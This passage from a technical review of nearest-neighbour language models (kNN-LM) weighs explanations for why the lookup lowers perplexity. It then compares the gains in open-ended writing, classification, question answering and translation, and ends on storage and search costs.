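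The lookup corrects some errors that further copies of the network do not. Averaging the predictions of separately trained models usually helps, because their errors partly cancel out, and Xu and colleagues compared the lookup with this kind of averaging. When they averaged two copies of the network trained from different random starting points, perplexity fell to 18.94, slightly better than one network with the lookup. But three networks plus a lookup did clearly better than four networks.

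In machine translation, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation is Meta-Optimizer on Output Projection Layer*, describe the lookup as a brief round of training that affects only the output layer and lasts for one token. Their derivation leaves out the softmax and works with the raw scores. If o(w) is the output vector of token w, mixing in the neighbours has roughly the same effect as replacing it with

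o′(w) = (1 − λ) · o(w) + (λ/τ) · Σ key(i), summed over the neighbours that w followed

Each neighbour adds its key to the output vector of the token that followed it. In the Middlemarch example, the two neighbours with the value "George" would move that token's output vector towards the current context, which would raise the token's score. An ordinary training step on the same neighbours makes nearly the same change, except that it also subtracts what the model already predicts.

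Leaving out the softmax makes this an approximation, so Gao and colleagues checked it on five German–English datasets. They trained the output layer on the neighbours that the search returned for each token. The lookup's predictions were closer to those of this trained layer than to those of the base model or a fully fine-tuned one. If the description is right, the lookup cannot correct a context vector that the network computed badly. Gao and colleagues found that a fully fine-tuned network recalled rare words from the new domain much better than the lookup did. Adding small trainable layers that improve the context vectors could close the gap.

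### Inexact search

Xu and colleagues found that approximate search gave a lower perplexity than exact search (19.17 against 19.74), although one would expect the reverse. Approximate search may miss some of the true nearest neighbours, and it computes distances from compressed keys. When they kept the neighbours it found but recomputed the distances exactly, perplexity was 19.67, so nearly all of the difference seemed to come from the distances.

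This comparison used a temperature of 1 throughout. When Xu and colleagues chose the best temperature for each version, exact distances did better than compressed ones on the full store, but the exact set of neighbours still did slightly worse than the approximate set. The benefit of approximation after tuning is therefore smaller than the results at temperature 1 suggest, and it comes from missing some true neighbours. This also removes most of the conflict with the 2019 result, in which exact distances also did better.

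Xu and colleagues suggest that an inexact search prevents overfitting. The base model has already trained on the stored text, so an exact search may rely too heavily on particular passages, and missing a few neighbours smooths the result. Two observations fit this idea. The model predicted long words and words that occur in varied contexts better with approximate neighbours, but it predicted words such as "Francisco", which nearly always follows "San", better with exact ones. In *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, halving the length of the keys from 1,024 numbers to 512 also lowered perplexity slightly, from 16.46 to 16.25. This evidence is indirect, and the effect may not hold for stored text that is new to the model.

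### Is the output layer too limited?

Xu and colleagues considered the softmax bottleneck a plausible explanation. Their vocabulary had 33,000 tokens, but the hidden vector had only 1,024 entries, so the model cannot produce some combinations of probabilities, whatever the hidden vector is. For example, suppose the hidden vector is a single number h, and three tokens have the output vectors −1, 0 and 1. Their scores are −h, 0 and h. The middle token's score always lies between the other two, so the model can never make both outer tokens more probable than the middle one. A lookup can do this, because if half the neighbours have the first token as their value and half the third, at equal distances, each of those tokens gets a probability of 0.5 and the middle token gets 0.

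*On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training* (Chiang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this limit matters in practice. The base model had a perplexity of 20.13 on WikiText, and adding a nearest-neighbour lookup to make a kNN-LM lowered it to 16.92. The researchers then kept the output layer fixed and searched, at each position in the text, for a hidden vector that would make it reproduce the kNN-LM's probabilities as closely as possible. These vectors gave a perplexity of 16.76 and an average KL divergence of only 0.07 from the kNN-LM's distribution, so the output layer could closely approximate those probabilities. Including the last feed-forward network in the search gave a perplexity of 16.78.

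The output layer can therefore predict as well as the lookup if it receives the right vector. This test rules out the softmax bottleneck, but it doesn't explain why training fails to make the earlier layers compute that vector. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward network may hold back the corrections that training sends to those layers. When they searched in smaller steps, the search through the feed-forward network reached 19.97, worse than the 16.70 reached through the output layer alone.

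Xu and colleagues ruled out several other ideas:

- The lookup gives zero probability to most tokens, so they tried removing the unlikely tokens from the base model's own predictions. This did not help.
- Some networks have words that can never come out as the most probable, whatever the context. They found no such words in their model or in the 2019 one.
- They trained a new network to match the base model's full probabilities rather than the single correct token, in case softer targets were the key. Mixing in this network brought no gain either.

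### Irrelevant detail in the training text

A fact in a training text usually comes with details that have nothing to do with it. Chiang and colleagues suspected that networks tie the fact too closely to those details, and that a lookup is less sensitive to them. To test this, they built a dataset called Macondo, which has 500 invented villagers with one to five children each. Each training sentence names a parent and a child and adds an irrelevant detail. For example, one states that Sal Gougis, who used to live in Chichester, is the parent of Montgomery. The test sentences leave out the detail.

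After training on these sentences, a perfect model would give each child of a parent with two children a probability of 0.5. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that GPT-2 XL gave to the children's names after 16,000 training steps, converted from the log-probabilities in the paper:

| Children per parent | Perfect model | GPT-2 XL | With lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
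| 2 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The lookup doubled the probability for parents with two children, but it was still far below what a perfect model would give. With five children, the lookup made almost no difference. Larger models did not solve the problem. Results for Mistral 7B were similar, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on a question-and-answer version without a lookup, also failed to generalise.

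The experiment shows a real weakness of training that a lookup partly makes up for. It is less clear whether this weakness explains much of the gain on ordinary text, because the sentences are artificial and the improvement is small. Chiang and colleagues write that the mechanism remains unclear. Keeping the examples is also not essential here, because a small network trained to predict values from keys did better than the lookup on Macondo.

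### Words that are rare in the store

If a store preserves what the weights lose, it should help most with rare words. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* tested this by counting how often each test token occurs in the store. The base model, GPT-2 XL, was trained on text that excluded Wikipedia, so the store was new to it, unlike in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

The standard test articles of WikiText-103 share many passages with the training articles. A new split moved the articles with the highest share of one-off word sequences into the validation and test sets. Looking up stored text lowered perplexity from 14.37 to 10.74 (25%) on the old test set and from 17.30 to 15.68 (9%) on the new one.

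They then compared the average probability that the neighbours and the base model gave to the true next token. For tokens that occur more than about 100,000 times in the store, the neighbours' probability was similar or higher. For rarer tokens it was lower, and the difference was largest for tokens with fewer than 1,000 occurrences. Changing the number of neighbours or the temperature did not reverse this. The table gives averages for four of the tokens:

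| True next token | Occurrences in store | Base model | Neighbours | How often the search found the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.518 | 0.137 | 60% |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 52% |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.309 | 0.016 | 57% |
| song | 67,141 | 0.421 | 0.525 | 99% |

The main cause is that the search often misses rare tokens. For tokens with fewer than ten occurrences, the 1,024 neighbours included the right token less than half the time. Even when the search finds the right token, the other neighbours may dilute its probability. "Intoxicated" has five entries, so at least 1,019 of the 1,024 neighbours must have other values, and its entries need to be much closer than the rest to gain a large share of the probability. Returning fewer neighbours reduces this dilution but makes misses more common. With 16 neighbours, the search missed more than half the time even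 for tokens with up to 10,000 occurrences.

The entries for a rare token are also more scattered. Their distances from their common centre vary more, and the closest entry to any one of them usually belongs to a different token, partly because some rare tokens have only one entry. When the next word is rare, the entries nearest to the context are therefore often for other words.

The search library also compresses each key from 1,600 numbers to 64 bytes, and the compressed keys are less accurate for rare tokens than for common ones. This seems to be a minor reason why the lookup helps some tokens less than others, because the correlation between a token's compression error and its gain from the lookup was only −0.20.

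The lookup can lower perplexity on rare words even when the neighbours give those words a lower average probability than the base model does. Suppose the base model gives two rare tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.01, and the neighbours give them 0 and 0.40. The neighbours' average is lower, 0.20 against 0.305. Yet mixing at λ = 0.25 gives 0.45 and 0.1075, and perplexity over the two tokens falls from 12.9 to 4.5. The paper acknowledges that average probabilities and perplexity can differ. Its averages show that the neighbours are usually a poor guide to rare words, but they do not establish its conclusion that the lookup does not help with them.

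A common word can follow an unusual passage, as "honour" does in the Anzac Day example. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* found almost no correlation between how often a token occurs and how often the one to five tokens before it occur together. It also found that neighbours gave no special advantage when those preceding tokens were a rare sequence. However, a key encodes hundreds or thousands of tokens, so the frequency of the last five is a poor guide to whether the store holds a passage on the same subject. These results are therefore consistent with the examples that Khandelwal and colleagues found, although a few examples cannot show how common such cases are.

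### Grammar with rare words

Liu and Kim tested whether a lookup helps a model get the grammar right around rare words. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as the number of a verb, and counted how often the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would be right half the time. They grouped the pairs by the average frequency of their content words. Low-frequency pairs averaged fewer than 1,000 occurrences, and high-frequency pairs averaged more than 10,000.

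The results for GPT-2 XL with 16 neighbours were:

| Grammatical feature | Word frequency | Base model | With lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | High | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Low | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Questions with "who", "what" and so on | High | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Questions with "who", "what" and so on | Low | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Relative clauses | High | 0.89 | 0.95 |
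| Relative clauses | Low | 0.41 | 0.70 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 15 percentage points on the low-frequency pairs and 2 points on the high-frequency ones. A smaller model that Liu and Kim trained on child-directed speech, stories and subtitles gained 14 points on low-frequency pairs and did not improve on high-frequency ones. In both models the lookup narrowed the gap between common and rare words but did not close it.

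The neighbours helped most when they contained the same grammatical construction as the test sentence. For low-frequency pairs, randomly chosen neighbours with the same construction worked better than the most similar neighbours without it. Searching with word vectors that capture meaning but not sentence structure mostly did no better than the base model. Using 16 neighbours worked better than using 1 or 1,024 on every low-frequency test, probably because distant neighbours add noise.

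These findings are compatible with the poor results for rare tokens. Both sentences in a pair contain much the same rare words, so a low probability for those words largely cancels out, and the lookup only has to favour the right form. Stored sentences about different things can provide evidence for that form. A store may therefore hold good evidence for how a rare word behaves in a sentence but too few examples to predict the word itself. Liu and Kim tested only three kinds of construction, in English and with two models, so the result may not extend to grammar in general.

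### How far the explanations conflict

The best-supported explanation is that the lookup combines predictions from two different layers of the network. Xu and colleagues reproduced about half the gain by doing this without a store. Other explanations may also hold, since the remaining half grows with the size of the store, and near-copies supply much of the gain on Wikipedia but little on books. Inexact search and a well-chosen temperature affect the size of the gain but don't cause it.

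The idea that the store works as a memory for rare things has the least support. It holds for distinctive passages that recur in nearly the same words, and for grammar around rare words, but poorly for predicting the rare words themselves. No experiment has yet separated the contributions of all these causes in a single model. The two most detailed studies also used different setups. Xu and colleagues mainly used a network trained on the text in the store, while the study of rare tokens used one that had never been trained on Wikipedia.

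A minority of tokens accounts for the improvement in each case. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation (2023)* found that the lookup improved predictions for only 42% of test tokens, even though overall perplexity fell. This matters when a model writes text one token at a time.

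## Does better prediction give better writing and answers?

For ordinary language models, lower perplexity usually goes with better results on tasks such as writing text, classifying documents, answering questions and translating. This link is much weaker when the improvement comes from looking up stored text. In published tests, the lookup has done little for open-ended writing and has slightly lowered scores on questions that need reasoning. It has helped most in translation, where the source sentence limits what the model can sensibly write.

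### Continuing a passage

*KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* reports a test of free writing on 5,000 passages from the WikiText-103 validation set. Each system received the first 128 tokens of a passage and wrote the next 256. The researchers tested three systems with and without a datastore of WikiText-103 training text: GPT-2 small (117 million weights) after further training on the same articles, the original kNN-LM from 2019, and TRIME, a model that learns to use a lookup during training. The lookup lowered perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6 for GPT-2, from 17.96 to 16.06 for kNN-LM and from 17.0 to 15.5 for TRIME.

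The researchers scored the writing with five automatic measures. MAUVE measures how similar a set of generated texts is to a set of human ones. Perplexity measures how hard the text is to predict for a larger model, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. RankGen scores how well a continuation fits the opening. The names score measures how closely the people, places and other named things in the continuation match those in the original article, and the last column measures how much the text repeats words.

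| System | MAUVE (higher is better) | GPT-3 perplexity (lower) | RankGen (higher) | Names (higher) | Repetition (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 77.7 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 14.2 | 56.7 |
| GPT-2 small with lookup | 79.2 | 14.8 | 11.7 | 13.1 | 53.3 |
| 2019 model | 89.5 | 20.4 | 12.9 | 12.1 | 41.8 |
| 2019 model with lookup | 90.7 | 28.9 | 12.5 | 9.8 | 37.9 |
| TRIME | 90.6 | 22.2 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 40.1 |
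| TRIME with lookup | 87.3 | 23.8 | 12.5 | 9.8 | 38.5 |

The lookup raised MAUVE slightly for two systems and lowered it for TRIME. In all three, it reduced repetition but raised the GPT-3 perplexity and lowered the names score. The lower names scores suggest that having real text to copy from did not make the models invent fewer facts. The score is only a rough guide, because a sensible continuation need not mention the same people as the original article.

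Changing how the program picks tokens made little difference. The table's scores come from nucleus sampling, in which the program draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 80% of the probability. When it always took the most probable token, or sampled from the top 40, the lookup changed MAUVE by less than half a point. On books, the lookup lowered perplexity only from 28.9 to 28.2, and the quality measures again disagreed.

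Three English teachers and editors compared 45 pairs of continuations, one from GPT-2 small and one from the same model with a lookup (the kNN-LM). They preferred the base model 51% of the time and the kNN-LM 49%. They found the choice difficult in 37% of cases, and all three agreed on only 17 of the 45 pairs. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was also small, and even if the 135 judgements were independent, the result would fit a true preference for the base model of about 43% to 59%. The test therefore rules out a large improvement from the lookup but not a modest one.

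The editors' comments show how weak both systems were. In one continuation, GPT-2 wrote that a man born in 1584 held an academy post until 1742. In another, the kNN-LM wrote that the northbound side of a Texas highway curved both northeast and northwest, then moved on to a medieval battle. GPT-2's continuation of the same opening ended up describing the Battle of the Falkland Islands. When both texts are this bad, small differences in word choice hardly affect the editors' judgement.

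### How perplexity can fall while most tokens get worse

The lookup raised the probability of the true next token for 42% of the test tokens and lowered it for the rest. It helped fewer than half of the tokens in every part of speech, and fewer than 40% of verbs, pronouns and adjectives. Yet adjectives were among the words whose perplexity fell most when Drozdov and colleagues tested the 2019 model.

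Both results are possible because mixing limits how much worse the prediction of a token can get, but not how much better. A token's negative log-probability can rise by at most −ln(1 − λ), which is 0.288 at λ = 0.25 and 1.05 at λ = 0.65.

In one test passage, a racing team "took until the middle of the season", and the next word is "to". The base model gave "to" a probability of 0.78 and the kNN-LM gave it 0.64, which raises the loss by 0.20 nats. Small increases like this are common.

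Consider an invented example in which a text has ten tokens. The neighbours predict the nine ordinary tokens less well than the base model does, but they nearly always get the one hard token right.

| | Base model | Neighbours | Mixed, λ = 0.25 | Change in negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine ordinary tokens | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.13 |
| One hard token | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.23 | −3.15 |

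The nine losses in log probability add up to 1.20, and the one gain is 3.15, so perplexity falls from 3.6 to 3.0 even though nine of the ten predictions got worse. The average probability of the true token also falls, from 0.36 to 0.34. Perplexity depends on the geometric mean of the probabilities, as *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* notes, and one very small probability lowers that mean sharply. Even if every other token lost the full 0.288, a gain of 3.15 on one token in eleven would still lower perplexity.

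The researchers' explanation is that, over a long text, the few large gains are lost among the many slightly worse predictions. This explanation is incomplete, because perplexity already counts the small losses, and the gains still outweigh them. The effect on writing also depends on how much each gain is worth to a reader. If a base model fails to predict that "Carmen" follows "Bizet's", it may write "opera" instead, and a reader who hasn't seen the original will not mind. Some gains also have little effect on the generated text. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 lowers its negative log-probability by 4.6, more than the hard token gained in the example. But the model would still write that token only once in a hundred tries, and nucleus sampling would usually exclude it.

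### Searching with the model's own text

The lookup also gets better queries in the usual perplexity test than when a model writes. In the test, the context at every step is human text, like the text in the store. When a model writes, it adds each new token to the context, so the query soon depends mostly on the model's own output, including its mistakes. Researchers use the term "exposure bias" for the resulting loss of quality.

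*KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* measured this with entropy, which is low when a distribution puts most of its probability on a few tokens and high when it spreads the probability widely. As the generated text grew longer, the entropy of the kNN distribution rose faster than the base model's. The lookup became less certain, though not necessarily less accurate. With a fixed λ, it still had a quarter of the weight in the final prediction.

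The researchers also suspect, but did not test, that a lookup makes it harder for a model to recover from a mistake. An ordinary model can often return to fluent text by relying mostly on the last few words. A lookup might instead find stored passages that resemble the mistake and make similar mistakes more likely. They suggest using the neighbours only when the kNN distribution is very confident, and developing new ways of choosing tokens. NEST, a later system that copies whole phrases from its store, is one attempt to solve the fluency problem.

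### Choosing a label

In classification, the model chooses among a few fixed answers, so it cannot drift off course. To classify a film review, a program can add "It was" to the end and check whether the model gives a higher probability to "great" or "terrible". Shi, Michael and colleagues (2022) tested this in *kNN-Prompt*, using GPT-2 large and a store of 465 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews. The nine tasks covered sentiment, topic, political bias and whether one sentence follows from another. A plain kNN-LM raised average accuracy only from 56.2% to 56.6%.

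The neighbours often did not include the label words. The kNN distribution covers at most 1,024 tokens, and a label had a probability above zero less than half the time. After a scathing review, the neighbours might include "silly" or "awful", but these did not count towards the label "terrible". Shi and colleagues therefore gave each label several words and added up their scores. They used the five words with vectors most similar to the label's, plus synonyms from a public database. Labels then had a probability above zero 78% of the time.

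They also corrected for words that are likely whatever the input. The program divides a word's probability after the whole prompt by its probability after the ending alone, such as "It was". The table shows the average accuracy for each combination:

| Scoring method | Without lookup | With lookup |
|---|---|---|
| One word per label | 56.2 | 56.6 |
| Several words per label | 63.4 | 66.5 |
| One word, with correction | 65.0 | 64.2 |
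| Several words, with correction | 67.1 | 69.6 |

The full system beats the plain base model by 13.4 points. Better scoring, which needs no stored text, accounts for 10.9 of those points, and the lookup adds the other 2.5. The lookup clearly helps only when each label has several words.

Some of that help comes from resolving ambiguity. GPT-2 classified a headline about "too few games" for Sony's PSP console as sports. The nearest stored contexts were also about video games, and their next words were "software" and "hardware", which changed the answer to technology.

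As with perplexity, a store that suits the task helps more than a big one. For customer reviews, 6 million tokens of Amazon reviews worked better than the full general store. Using a store from the right domain did about as well as training GPT-2 further on the same text. Accuracy on customer reviews was 84.3% with the store and 84.1% with further training, and on political bias it was 60.0% and 61.1%. The advantage over the base model was much smaller when the prompt included four worked examples. On film reviews, the full system then reached 79.4% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for the base model with no lookup or special scoring.

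The gains were also smaller with stronger base models. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2025) ran the same nine tasks on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which have seven to eight billion weights. They used a store of 610 million tokens from the same kinds of sources, the same correction for common words and, where they could, several words per label. The lookup raised average accuracy over the nine tasks by 0.7 points for Llama-2 and 0.1 for Llama-3, and lowered it by 0.3 for Mistral. Part of the difference from the GPT-2 results may come from λ, which was 0.3 for GPT-2 and 0.1 or 0.2 here.

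Some of the gains were accidental. A second store, made from 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks, helped Llama-2 classify a film review as positive. One of the neighbours was a passage on coding data, in which higher scores "indicate a more" positive response. The passage had nothing to do with films, but the word "positive" matched the correct label.

The grammar tests by Liu and Kim also offer a fixed choice, and they leave open whether the gains would carry over to writing.

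### Answering questions

Geng and colleagues also tested eleven tasks that need knowledge, common sense or arithmetic. With three models, that makes 33 comparisons. The general store lowered the score in 27 of them, raised it in five and made no difference in one. The table shows some of the results alongside two of the classification tasks:

| Task | Llama-2-7B: without → with | Llama-3-8B: without → with | Mistral-7B: without → with |
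|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of customer reviews | 74.6 → 77.0 | 79.1 → 80.5 | 81.9 → 82.2 |
| Topic of news stories | 81.3 → 81.5 | 79.2 → 79.3 | 73.6 → 73.6 |
| Questions people typed into a search engine (Natural Questions) | 23.2 → 22.5 | 23.6 → 24.0 | 20.6 → 20.6 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 57.0 → 56.2 | 55.8 → 53.8 | 58.8 → 57.4 |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 64.5 → 63.7 | 66.0 → 64.7 | 69.1 → 68.2 |
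| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 14.8 → 12.1 | 45.7 → 44.3 | 36.3 → 36.5 |

Most of the losses are a point or less, but they are consistent. The textbook store did not help with mathematics either. Llama-2 scored 13.5 on GSM8K with that store, which was better than with the general store but worse than with no store.

One of the paper's examples shows what goes wrong. The question asks which two rivers meet in the town where Copsi went to live when he became earl of Northumbria. The town is York, and the rivers are the Ouse and the Foss. The program has to complete the sentence "The two rivers are". The search found one passage saying that William the Conqueror sent Copsi back to York and another saying that York stands where the Ouse and the Foss meet, which together answer the question. But it also found a passage about a publisher called Two Rivers Press, which "was founded" in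 Reading.

The base model gave "Ouse", the right answer, a probability of 0.02 and "founded", which makes no sense here, 0.01. The neighbours gave them 0.04 and 0.15. An equal mix gives 0.03 and 0.08, so the lookup ranked "founded" above "Ouse".

A person would use the first passage to identify the town and the second to find its rivers. kNN-LM has no step for combining passages this way. It weights neighbours only by similarity, so a passage with similar wording can count for more than one that contains the answer.

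The same thing happens with simpler questions. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the base model correctly answered "Tesco". The neighbours included contexts such as "Supermarket giant", followed by "Asda", and the kNN-LM answered "Asda". In a counting task, the base model correctly added up three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets to get 11. The neighbours came from textbook passages about passwords and delivery routes, and they changed the answer to 10. The search correctly retrieved contexts where a number came next, but the right number depended on the question.

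Geng and colleagues then checked whether better search would solve the problem. They built stores from the test questions and answers themselves, so that the right answer was always among the neighbours. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

| Task | Perplexity: without → with | Score: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 255.8 → 9.4 | 55.8 → 95.6 |
| Natural Questions | 112.6 → 8.9 | 23.6 → 46.4 |
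| HotpotQA (questions that combine two facts) | 158.3 → 8.2 | 25.1 → 49.9 |

Accuracy roughly doubled on the last two tasks, but the system still failed more than half the time even when it had the answer. Geng and colleagues conclude that poor search is only part of the problem and that the test sets an upper limit on how well a kNN-LM can reason.

That limit probably depends on λ. For Llama-3-8B they had chosen λ = 0.1. Even if all the neighbours give the right token, that adds only 0.1 to its probability. If the base model gives the right token 0.01 and a wrong one 0.5, mixing gives 0.109 and 0.45, so the wrong token is still more likely. The perplexities in the table fit this account, since a token that gets 0.1 from the neighbours and almost nothing from the base model has a perplexity of about 10. This addition of 0.1 would then explain both the large fall in perplexity and the modest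 rise in accuracy, and a higher λ might have done better in this artificial test.

### Translating

The strongest results come from machine translation. *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues, 2020) applied the lookup to a model that translates one token at a time. Each key encodes the whole source sentence and the translation so far, and the value is the next token of a human translation. A query therefore finds places where a translator handled similar content at a similar point in the sentence.

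"Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation" scored translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. A store of 770 million tokens raised a strong German–English news model from 37.6 to 39.1, although the model had already trained on the same text. The gains were much larger on five kinds of text the model had not specialised in: medicine, law, IT manuals, the Koran and film subtitles. A separate store for each domain raised the average score from 33.8 to 42.6, and one store for all of them raised it to 43.0. The best earlier method, which trained models on selected domain text, reached 41.3. A store of general news raised the average by only one point.

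The best λ, the weight on the neighbours, was 0.7 or 0.8 in the new domains, so the neighbours supplied most of each prediction. Free writing with that much weight on the neighbours would probably go badly, but in translation the source sentence constrains the output. The source is human text, is part of every query, and stays the same even when the translation goes wrong. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* similarly argues that translation is a poor test of free writing because the task is constrained and the inputs are short.

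The source sentence can help with words that are missing from the store. In one test, the program had to write the surname Haysom, which was not in the store and which the model splits into "Hay" and "som". The search found names such as Hayes and Haydn for the first piece and Grissom and Folsom for the second, and these neighbours alone were enough to spell the name.

BLEU may exaggerate the gain, because it rewards a translation for using the same words as the reference, and a store of medical translations is full of the expected wording. Tokarchuk, Troshin and Niculae (2025), in *Angular Dispersion Accelerates k-Nearest Neighbors Machine Translation*, also report COMET, a trained network that scores how well a translation matches the source and the reference in meaning. Their results for German to English were:

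| Domain | BLEU: without → with | COMET: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 40.4 → 55.0 | 83.1 → 84.4 |
| Law | 45.8 → 61.0 | 85.2 → 87.0 |
| IT | 37.6 → 45.1 | 82.1 → 83.1 |
| Koran | 16.9 → 20.8 | 72.5 → 72.4 |

In another of their tests, the lookup raised both BLEU and COMET by 0.9 in Romanian–English news translation. In medicine, it raised BLEU by 14.6 but COMET by only 1.4. The two scales are not comparable point for point, but much of the BLEU gain in specialised text probably comes from a closer match to the reference's vocabulary and phrasing. A hospital or law firm may want that, but the improvement in meaning is smaller than the BLEU scores suggest.

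Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, tested translation from 51 languages into English on TED talk transcripts. The lookup raised average BLEU from 23.4 to 27.0. The average gain was 4.5 points for Slavic languages with large stores, but only 2.3 for those with fewer than a million entries.

Stores from related languages made up some of the difference. The score for Belarusian rose from 19.2 to 20.9 with its own store of 116,000 entries, and to 22.4 with a Ukrainian store 25 times the size. This works because a multilingual model gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors in both languages, and the values in both stores are English tokens.

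### Small models, small stores and the choice of λ

Most of these experiments used the λ that gave the lowest perplexity, which may not suit other tasks. In the free-writing tests, it did not always give the best MAUVE score. For question answering, Geng and colleagues also searched for the λ that gave the right answers the highest probability on a small set of labelled examples, using the general store. The best value was close to zero for OpenBookQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so the lookup had almost no effect. For three sentiment tasks it was between 0.09 and 0.22. Retuning λ would therefore not have turned the losses on the three question-answering datasets into gains, at least with a single value for every token.

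Prediction also improved less than in 2019. The general store lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text by 8% for Llama-2-7B and about 4% for the two newer models, compared with 14% for the original kNN-LM. When Geng and colleagues dropped test documents that shared eight tokens in a row with the store, the gain shrank to between 1% and 3% for the two Llama models, and Mistral's perplexity rose slightly, from 12.58 to 12.72. The reasoning results for these models are therefore better evidence of the harm a lookup can do than of whether a large gain in prediction would carry over to reasoning.

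The favourable results have similar limits. Shi and colleagues tested only GPT-2 models, and the translation model in Stap's experiments had 418 million weights, far fewer than the general-purpose models people now also use for translation. The stores for free writing held about 100 million tokens, although kNN-LM had already used a store of 3 billion in 2019. Geng and colleagues lacked the resources to go beyond 610 million. They think a larger store of general web text is unlikely to improve reasoning, but they don't rule it out.

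## What does the lookup cost, and how is it made cheaper?

The vectors in a datastore take up far more space than the text they encode, and searching them for every predicted token often takes longer than running the base model. Researchers have reduced both storage and search time by compressing the vectors, merging entries and skipping some searches. Several groups have trained a network to replace the datastore.

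### Storage

Programs usually keep each number of a key in two bytes, so a key with 1,024 numbers takes 2,048 bytes. A store of 150 million tokens, about the size that Xu and colleagues used, then needs

150,000,000 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 307 GB

The keys take 307 GB, about 500 times as much as the text they index, which is stored as four-byte values totalling 0.6 GB. Compressing each key to 64 bytes, as Khandelwal and colleagues did, reduces the keys to about 10 GB.

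Larger models have longer vectors, often 4,096 numbers, and so need more space for the same text:

| Tokens in the store | Numbers per key | Full keys | Keys compressed to 64 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1,024 | 307 GB | 9.6 GB |
| 5 billion | 4,096 | 41 TB | 320 GB |
| 1 trillion | 4,096 | 8.2 PB (8,200 TB) | 64 TB |

A program needs the full keys to build the index and to compute exact distances, but it can search with the compressed keys alone. Once the keys existed, Khandelwal and colleagues needed about two hours on a single processor to build the index for 103 million tokens. The time grows in proportion to the number of entries, so a trillion tokens would take roughly 19,000 processor-hours, which can be split across many machines.

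### How the index works

An exact search compares the query with every key. With 103 million keys of 1,024 numbers each, the search takes more than 100 billion subtractions and as many multiplications for each predicted token.

To avoid most of this work, the index groups the keys into clusters. It finds the cluster centres by running k-means on a sample of the keys (a million in the 2019 system). K-means assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. The index then files every key under its nearest centre. At prediction time, the program searches only the clusters whose centres are closest to the query. In the 2019 system an average cluster held about 25,000 keys, so the 32 clusters it searched held about 800,000, or 0.8% of the store. The search misses any true neighbour that lies just across a boundary in an unsearched cluster.

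Within those clusters, the program compares the query with keys compressed by product quantisation. This method cuts each key into short pieces and replaces each piece with the index of the most similar entry in a list of typical pieces. Real systems learn a separate list for each piece position, again with k-means. For a small example, suppose that keys have four numbers, the program cuts them into halves, and both halves share one list of four entries.

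Take the key (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7). The list entry closest to its first half is (1, 0), which is number 1, and the entry closest to its second half is (0, 1), which is number 2. The program stores the key as the code "1, 2". When the query (0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.9) arrives, the program first computes the squared distance from each half of the query to each list entry:

| Number | List entry | Distance from the query's first half | Distance from the query's second half |
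|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.20 | 1.30 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The estimated distance to the key with code "1, 2" is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, while the true squared distance is 0.13. They differ because the estimate uses (1, 0, 0, 1), the vector the code stands for, instead of the key itself. Every other key with the same code gets the same estimate. But each further key takes only two table lookups and one addition.

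A 64-byte code for a key of 1,024 numbers works the same way, with 64 pieces of 16 numbers each. Each list has 256 entries, so one byte can identify an entry. In practice, as Tokarchuk and colleagues explain, the index compresses the difference between a key and the centre of its cluster. These differences are smaller than the keys, so rounding them causes less error.

### How slow the search is

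*Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* ran the search on 32 processor cores and the base model on one graphics card. On WikiText-103, the base model alone processed 3,847 tokens a second, and the kNN-LM processed 277. The base model therefore took 0.26 milliseconds per token and the search took 3.35 milliseconds, or 93% of the total. Reading the neighbours' full keys from disk to compute exact distances cut the speed to less than one token a second.

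The same search slows a bigger base model proportionally less, because the model itself takes longer per token. In *Memory Decoder*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a kNN-LM with a base model of 1.5 billion weights took 2.17 times as long as the base model alone.

### Fewer searches, fewer entries and shorter keys

*Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* reports tests of three ways to make the lookup more efficient, separately and together. The researchers ran the tests on WikiText-103, with a base model trained on the stored text, and on a collection of legal texts, with a base model trained on news.

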